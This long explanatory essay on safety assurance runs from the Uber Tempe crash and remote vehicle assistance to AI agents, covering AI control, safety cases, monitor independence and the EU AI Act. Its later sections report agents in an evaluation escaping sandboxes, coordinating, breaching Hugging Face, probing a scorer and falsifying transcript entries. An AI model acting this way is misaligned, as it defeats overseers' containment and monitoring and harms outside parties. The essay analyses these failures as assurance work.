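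The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman already required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers had made the software suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator received no alert when that second began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. Even then the software did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision completely. The software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

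The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the test software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results were optimistic. But in a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

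The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with 1 second left. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Uber had put two people in each car until the autumn of 2017, when it decided that a new tablet made note-taking simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The change let it run more cars. Uber had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

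| Step | What the design assumed | Field whose assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| The classification keeps changing | An object keeps its class long enough to predict its path, and pedestrians use crosswalks | Machine learning |
| Volvo's emergency brake is off | The remaining safeguards cover what it would have done | Reliability engineering |
| Braking waits for one second | The operator has already seen the danger and will act | Human factors, in a decision by software engineers |
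| The operator watches her phone | Training and a rule keep one person attentive | Human factors |
| Few people review the video | Managers will hear about a problem before it matters | Safety management, which all the fields rely on |

The one-second braking delay connects these failures. The engineers' worry about false alarms was reasonable, but they justified the delay by relying on the operator when the company had little evidence that its operators were watching the road.

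After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera system began to address the failures of oversight.

### Help from a distance

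A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so companies employ remote assistants who help the software interpret confusing scenes. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked seven American companies how they use these assistants. His office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March. Nearly all the companies said that their assistants give advice and do not drive. Tesla's assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

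All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, which an assessor must know to work out whether an assistant will be free. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each car needed help once an hour and each request took a minute to answer, the assistants would be busy 71 per cent of the time. If every car needed help twice as often, the assistants could not keep up.

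Such a surge is likely to have a shared cause, just as contaminated fluid can disable two brake circuits at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent a burst of requests for confirmation. Waymo said the backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Nobody could have predicted the backlog from the average workload.

Markey's office also collected figures for the average one-way connection delay, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up half of its assistants and need only a local driving licence. His office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but says no one has established a limit for remote advice. At the delivery vehicle's speed, a vehicle travels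 2.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. An assistant probably needs much longer than that to understand an unfamiliar street, so the companies' figures leave out most of the delay that matters. To find out whether location or licences affect safety, regulators would need to compare how often the two groups give wrong answers.

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this, because an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. The software requests help when it cannot interpret a scene, so it may also be unable to recognise a bad answer. Treating the assistant and the software as checks on each other in a fault tree would require evidence that each can detect the other's mistakes.

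### Firefighters at the kerb

Several companies told Markey that their cars pull over or otherwise reach a safe state if they lose contact with an assistant. That may protect the passengers, but it can also leave an empty car in front of a fire engine. In January 2023 San Francisco firefighters, who were neither Cruise's customers nor its employees, had to supervise one of its cars in the middle of a fire, and broke its window to stop it driving over their hoses.

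The problem has continued as fleets have grown. In July 2026 NHTSA called on companies to fix it and planned to meet developers within weeks, Stillman reported. A month earlier the agency had proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and federal standards do not require a steering wheel. A police officer could not drive away a car that had neither. She would have to reach someone at the company, so the emergency service's response time would also depend on the remote staff's workload and the telephone line. Waymo has a trained team in the United States to deal with collisions, police and towing, according to Axios.

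A safety case can treat emergency crews as users of the vehicle, even though they did not choose to use it. The delivery vehicle's makers might time firefighters who have never seen it as they move it out of the way at night, wearing gloves. The makers would also have to resolve a conflict with Koopman's rule after the Cruise crash, that a car should not move until the position of anyone who might be underneath it is certain. A firefighter can settle that question by looking under the vehicle, provided the makers have given her a way to enter what she finds and have prevented anyone else from using it to steal the vehicle.

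### Protection or a place to put the blame

Supporters of human supervision can also cite the Tempe crash. An attentive driver would probably have prevented it or lessened the impact, and Uber had left out precautions that it added within months of the crash. On this view, a company should design supervision as carefully as it designs brakes, by limiting the length of shifts, measuring attention, giving operators enough time to respond and testing whether they succeed. At the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, the British regulators expected both proof that people can intervene and measures against foreseeable misuse by operators.

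Opponents think that supervision mainly gives a company someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and listed Uber's safety management among the contributing factors. It also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, but the criminal consequences also fell on the operator. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

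She did break a clear rule, and an operator who merely daydreamed would be a stronger example for the opponents, but their argument does not require her to be blameless. A safeguard that works only if an employee does something most people cannot keep up for long deserves little credit in a fault tree, whoever is at fault when it fails.

The two sides disagree about how often an ordinary operator, well into an ordinary shift, would catch a rare failure in time. Companies could measure this with simulated emergencies. Airport security already does something similar, using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The delivery company could occasionally show an operator a recorded scene in which a vehicle fails to slow for a pedestrian, and log whether he orders a stop within two seconds. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 tests without a miss would support the claim that operators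 miss no more than one such failure in 100. With 50 operators each tested once a month, that would take six months.

The tests would have to be rare, because frequent ones would keep operators more alert than real work does. Bainbridge also warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially increases its failures. The company should vary the number of vehicles each person watches and the rate of false alarms, and repeat the tests after every change to the detector. It should also compare the operators with a vehicle that brakes whenever its detector is uncertain. If operators catch nearly everything under realistic conditions and prevent harm that automatic braking does not, the analysts can include them in the calculation. If operators miss a quarter of the planted emergencies, as Mackworth's volunteers missed a quarter of the jumps, the analysts would have to lower their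 figure from 99 per cent to 75, which would still apply only to the scenes that the detector refers to operators.

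## Whether the approach carries over to AI agents

The operator who watches ten delivery vehicles at least knows that they can only drive, brake and wait. Suppose the company also uses an AI agent in its office. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by reading files, sending messages, or writing and running code. This one can use the company's email, order database and fleet software, and its task is to reduce late deliveries. It might find shorter routes, but it might also raise the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian, as the intruder did, because the vehicles would then arrive sooner. This could happen without any part failing or anyone attacking the company.

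Engineers could apply hazard analysis, safety cases and monitoring to an AI agent. But they developed these methods for machines whose limits they could specify, and an agent has fewer limits of that kind.

### No fixed scope and no settled list of hazards

The delivery vehicle's makers could state its operational design domain in one sentence. The office agent's domain is whatever its passwords and network connections let it reach, and it may find more of them as it works. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on American defence policy, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". For an agent, somebody has to define that scope and show that the agent stays inside it.

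Engineers assessing AI agents have no agreed list of hazards to start from, whereas brake designers can consult decades of accident reports. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This was sensible, but OpenAI identified each hazard only after it had occurred. STPA might do better because it starts from losses, such as damage to another company's systems. However, its analysts then examine every command, and an agent that writes its own code has no finite list of commands.

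Capabilities also change from one model to the next. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that a business using another firm's model may not control when that model changes. A newer model can also behave worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator TheZvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going beyond its task. OpenAI cancelled the release. An assessor who had relied on the old model's record to judge the new one would have been wrong.

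Unlike a mechanical part such as a brake pad, an AI agent may work around a safeguard that keeps it from finishing a task. This is the most important difference for assurance. A threat model for an agent has to include the agent itself among the possible attackers, even if no outsider has tampered with it.

### AI safety and AI security

Two research communities study these problems, and they developed separately. "AI safety" became the usual name for work on harm that an AI system might cause by pursuing the wrong goal. An influential agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. "AI security" began with research on fooling spam filters and image classifiers, and expanded to protecting models and their data from theft and tampering.

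A safety researcher would ask whether the office agent might raise the detector's threshold on its own, and a security researcher would ask whether a customer could make it do so by emailing hidden instructions. The first might retrain the model and the second might filter its incoming mail, but requiring a named engineer to approve any change to the detector would block both routes. The labels "safety" and "security" don't reliably show who does which work. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to fund research on alignment, which aims to make models act as people intend, since changing its name from the AI Safety Institute.

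Researchers have proposed several ways to join the communities. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue that the two fields have inconsistent definitions because they developed separately, and offer a shared framework of terms. Zhao would keep the concepts apart and coordinate the assessments, as Johnson and Kelly do for machinery. A third proposal, AI control, applies a security method to a safety problem. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced it in 2023. They treat a model as a possibly disloyal employee and test whether the precautions around it would hold if it deliberately tried to defeat them.

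AI control suits agents better than a shared vocabulary alone would because it produces a test, although that test has the usual limits of attack testing.

### The dependability view and the reply to it

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby bring long experience with aircraft and other critical systems to AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they examine AI developers' safety frameworks by asking four questions: what the system is, how good it has to be, how its criticality should affect its development, and how much people should trust it. They worry that developers draw the system's boundary too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. They also think the assurance methods lack theories for predicting a model's behaviour.

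They stress that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that the methods used for everyday systems do not scale up to that level. An engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards 10⁻⁸ failures an hour for driver-assistance systems. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure. If an AI agent behaves well on each of 900 test tasks, the same rule shows only that it misbehaves on fewer than about one task in 300, provided that real tasks resemble the tests.

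They propose relying less on the model. As Zhao summarises their work, engineers should surround the part nobody can explain with layered defences, diverse components, monitors and simpler guards that they can argue about with confidence. The radar monitor on the delivery vehicle is one such guard. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) also call for strictly deductive arguments, which can require more evidence.

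Lee and colleagues reply that classical safety cases assume a precise specification and predictable parts, and that frontier models (the most capable of their time) have neither. Safety cases for these models would also use statistical reasoning and inference to the best explanation. There is often no certified system or correct answer to compare a model with, so developers may have to argue that the model adds no more risk than what people already use.

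In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments about advanced AI into four kinds:

- **Inability.** The model cannot cause a catastrophe, even without precautions.
- **Control.** The precautions would stop it if it tried.
- **Trustworthiness.** It would not try, even if it could.
- **Deference.** Trustworthy AI advisers judge the system safe.

An argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it stops holding when a more capable model arrives. An argument from control is close to the dependability view, since trust rests on the guards. The main disagreement is over trustworthiness. Lee and colleagues would accept good behaviour across many tests as part of the support for a claim of trustworthiness, while Bloomfield and Rushby would want a theory that explains why the behaviour should continue in untested conditions. No such theory exists for large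 language models, so on Bloomfield and Rushby's view assurance has to depend mostly on the guards for now. That conclusion is sound only if the guards are simpler than the system they guard and somebody has assessed them as critical equipment.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. Agents escaped the sandboxes, cooperated with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

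OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. An internal team noticed some of it late that month. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service that the sandboxes shared. The security team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Within days, the agents found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion a day later.

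OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises over six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

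| What people relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| The sandboxes keep agents off the internet and apart from each other | Agents found gaps in a service that all the sandboxes used |
| An agent that cannot do its task stops | Agents kept going, by increasingly risky means |
| A test of one agent shows what it can do | Agents pooled discoveries and divided the work |
| Monitors will flag dangerous behaviour | The monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these evaluations |
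| Staff pass warnings to whoever needs them | The leaders of the July response did not know of the message board seen in May |
| Transcripts show what the agents did | About 7 per cent of those METR evaluated contained some falsified entries, all small in scale |

OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to public models, because testing with them on could understate what a model can do. With no monitors running either, containment depended entirely on the sandbox. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this evaluation. The arrangement resembles Uber's in Tempe, where engineers restricted the car's automatic braking because they assumed someone was watching the road.

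A flaw in the test set also contributed to the security breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 22 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks (198 of 898), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. According to METR, the agents involved usually had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. A machine-learning engineer would see such tasks as errors that lower a score, and nobody had reason to treat them as a hazard until agents responded by looking for ways to cheat.

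The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions a primary driver. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, which means that much of the agents' effort could not have improved their scores.

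METR acknowledges limits to its evidence. OpenAI supplied the data, defined the period under study and could redact non-public material, though METR says no undisclosed redaction mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not check OpenAI's report or its planned fixes. METR has since asked for independent investigations into root causes, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

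CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. Neither profession could have fixed both problems alone. Security repairs to the shared service in early July left the agents' persistence unchanged. Better-behaved agents would still have left the security gaps open to an outside attacker.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training frontier models. They cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards its successes. They do not cover how the company or its customers later use the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out three layers:

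- **Alignment training.** Developers remove tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that someone is testing them. Too much of this recognition should block further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers use versions of the model in training to attack the sandboxes and every service it could touch, then close the gaps. They keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite.
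- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for harmful actions, calls a person and automatically pauses the run before harm results.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they may be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. The guidelines directly address several failures from July, including the broken tasks and the altered transcripts, but they set out good practice more than a finished argument. A reviewer would still need to know how often each layer may fail and what evidence would count against it.

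By 18 November OpenAI had added a fourth layer and extended the scheme to the use of models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls once the model has wider access. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. Each stage requires a safety review, which OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine. This process is less independent than vehicle type approval. TheZvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027, but it would belong to the industry it sets standards for.

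At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that all developers show sufficient safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Thresholds could give an agent's safety case something like an operational design domain, since the safety argument would be valid up to a stated level of capability and require new evidence beyond that. Developers would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

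### Whether the three layers are independent

Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent in 100 tries to exceed its task, the sandbox fails in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 20. If the layers fail independently, multiplying these rates gives one unnoticed escape in two million runs. But if most test runs involved well-behaved agents, the sandbox's record is weak evidence of how well it contains an agent that is trying to get out. Against such agents, the sandbox might fail one time in ten, and the monitor might miss one in four of the agents skilled enough to get past it. That gives one unnoticed escape in 4,000 runs. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and at this rate 20,000 runs would produce five unnoticed escapes on average, instead of almost none.

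A more capable model may be better at finding gaps in a sandbox, recognising a test and concealing what it does. One improvement in training could therefore weaken all three layers at once, and no test of the previous model would reveal this.

Alignment training can also damage monitoring. Monitors read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If a grader rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write it while behaving as before. OpenAI's guidelines therefore keep automatic graders from seeing the reasoning. A model could still leave its plans out of its reasoning for other reasons, so OpenAI tests how much its models' reasoning reveals.

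The monitors are also AI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If a monitor and the model it monitors share training data or methods, they may share blind spots, like two brake controllers built to the same flawed design. A telecoms practitioner quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wants one AI system to produce the guardrails and another to produce what they guard, for the same reason that developers should not test their own code. Using a different company's model as the monitor would help, though many companies train on similar text.

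Some of OpenAI's changes make the layers more independent. Agents cannot rewrite the transcripts of their own activity, because these are kept in write-once storage. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a central control can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the project has not built its own shutdown.

OpenAI has also replayed the July records through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is limited evidence that the monitors would catch a new incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to improve them. It partly resembles testing a detector on its training images.

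An escape on 20 September is better evidence because it was unplanned. A model in training got past the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Monitoring worked even though containment had failed, as it should when the layers are independent, but one case cannot show how often that will happen.

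In the human part of the layer, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and responders should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been enough in July, but it may not be enough when agents are faster or responders are used to false alarms. This is why the automatic pause in the September guidelines matters.

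### What Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts several professions' concerns into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must also stay aware of the tendency to trust automation too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, make the system resilient to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

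These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws. Articles 14 and 15 would not bind the delivery vehicle's makers directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to vehicle-approval law. Future rules under that law must take these requirements into account.

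The articles fit agents imperfectly. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, and a general agent may both screen job applicants and repair software. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but the agents in July were OpenAI's own, working under its instructions. A regulator might treat their behaviour as a fault within the system and apply the robustness requirement instead. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but sets no limit on how long stopping may take.

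The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so the two articles would not have covered the July evaluation even if they had been in force. Separate duties have applied to the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, including risk assessment, adversarial testing, adequate cybersecurity and reporting of serious incidents. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies its process for these risks to its released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.
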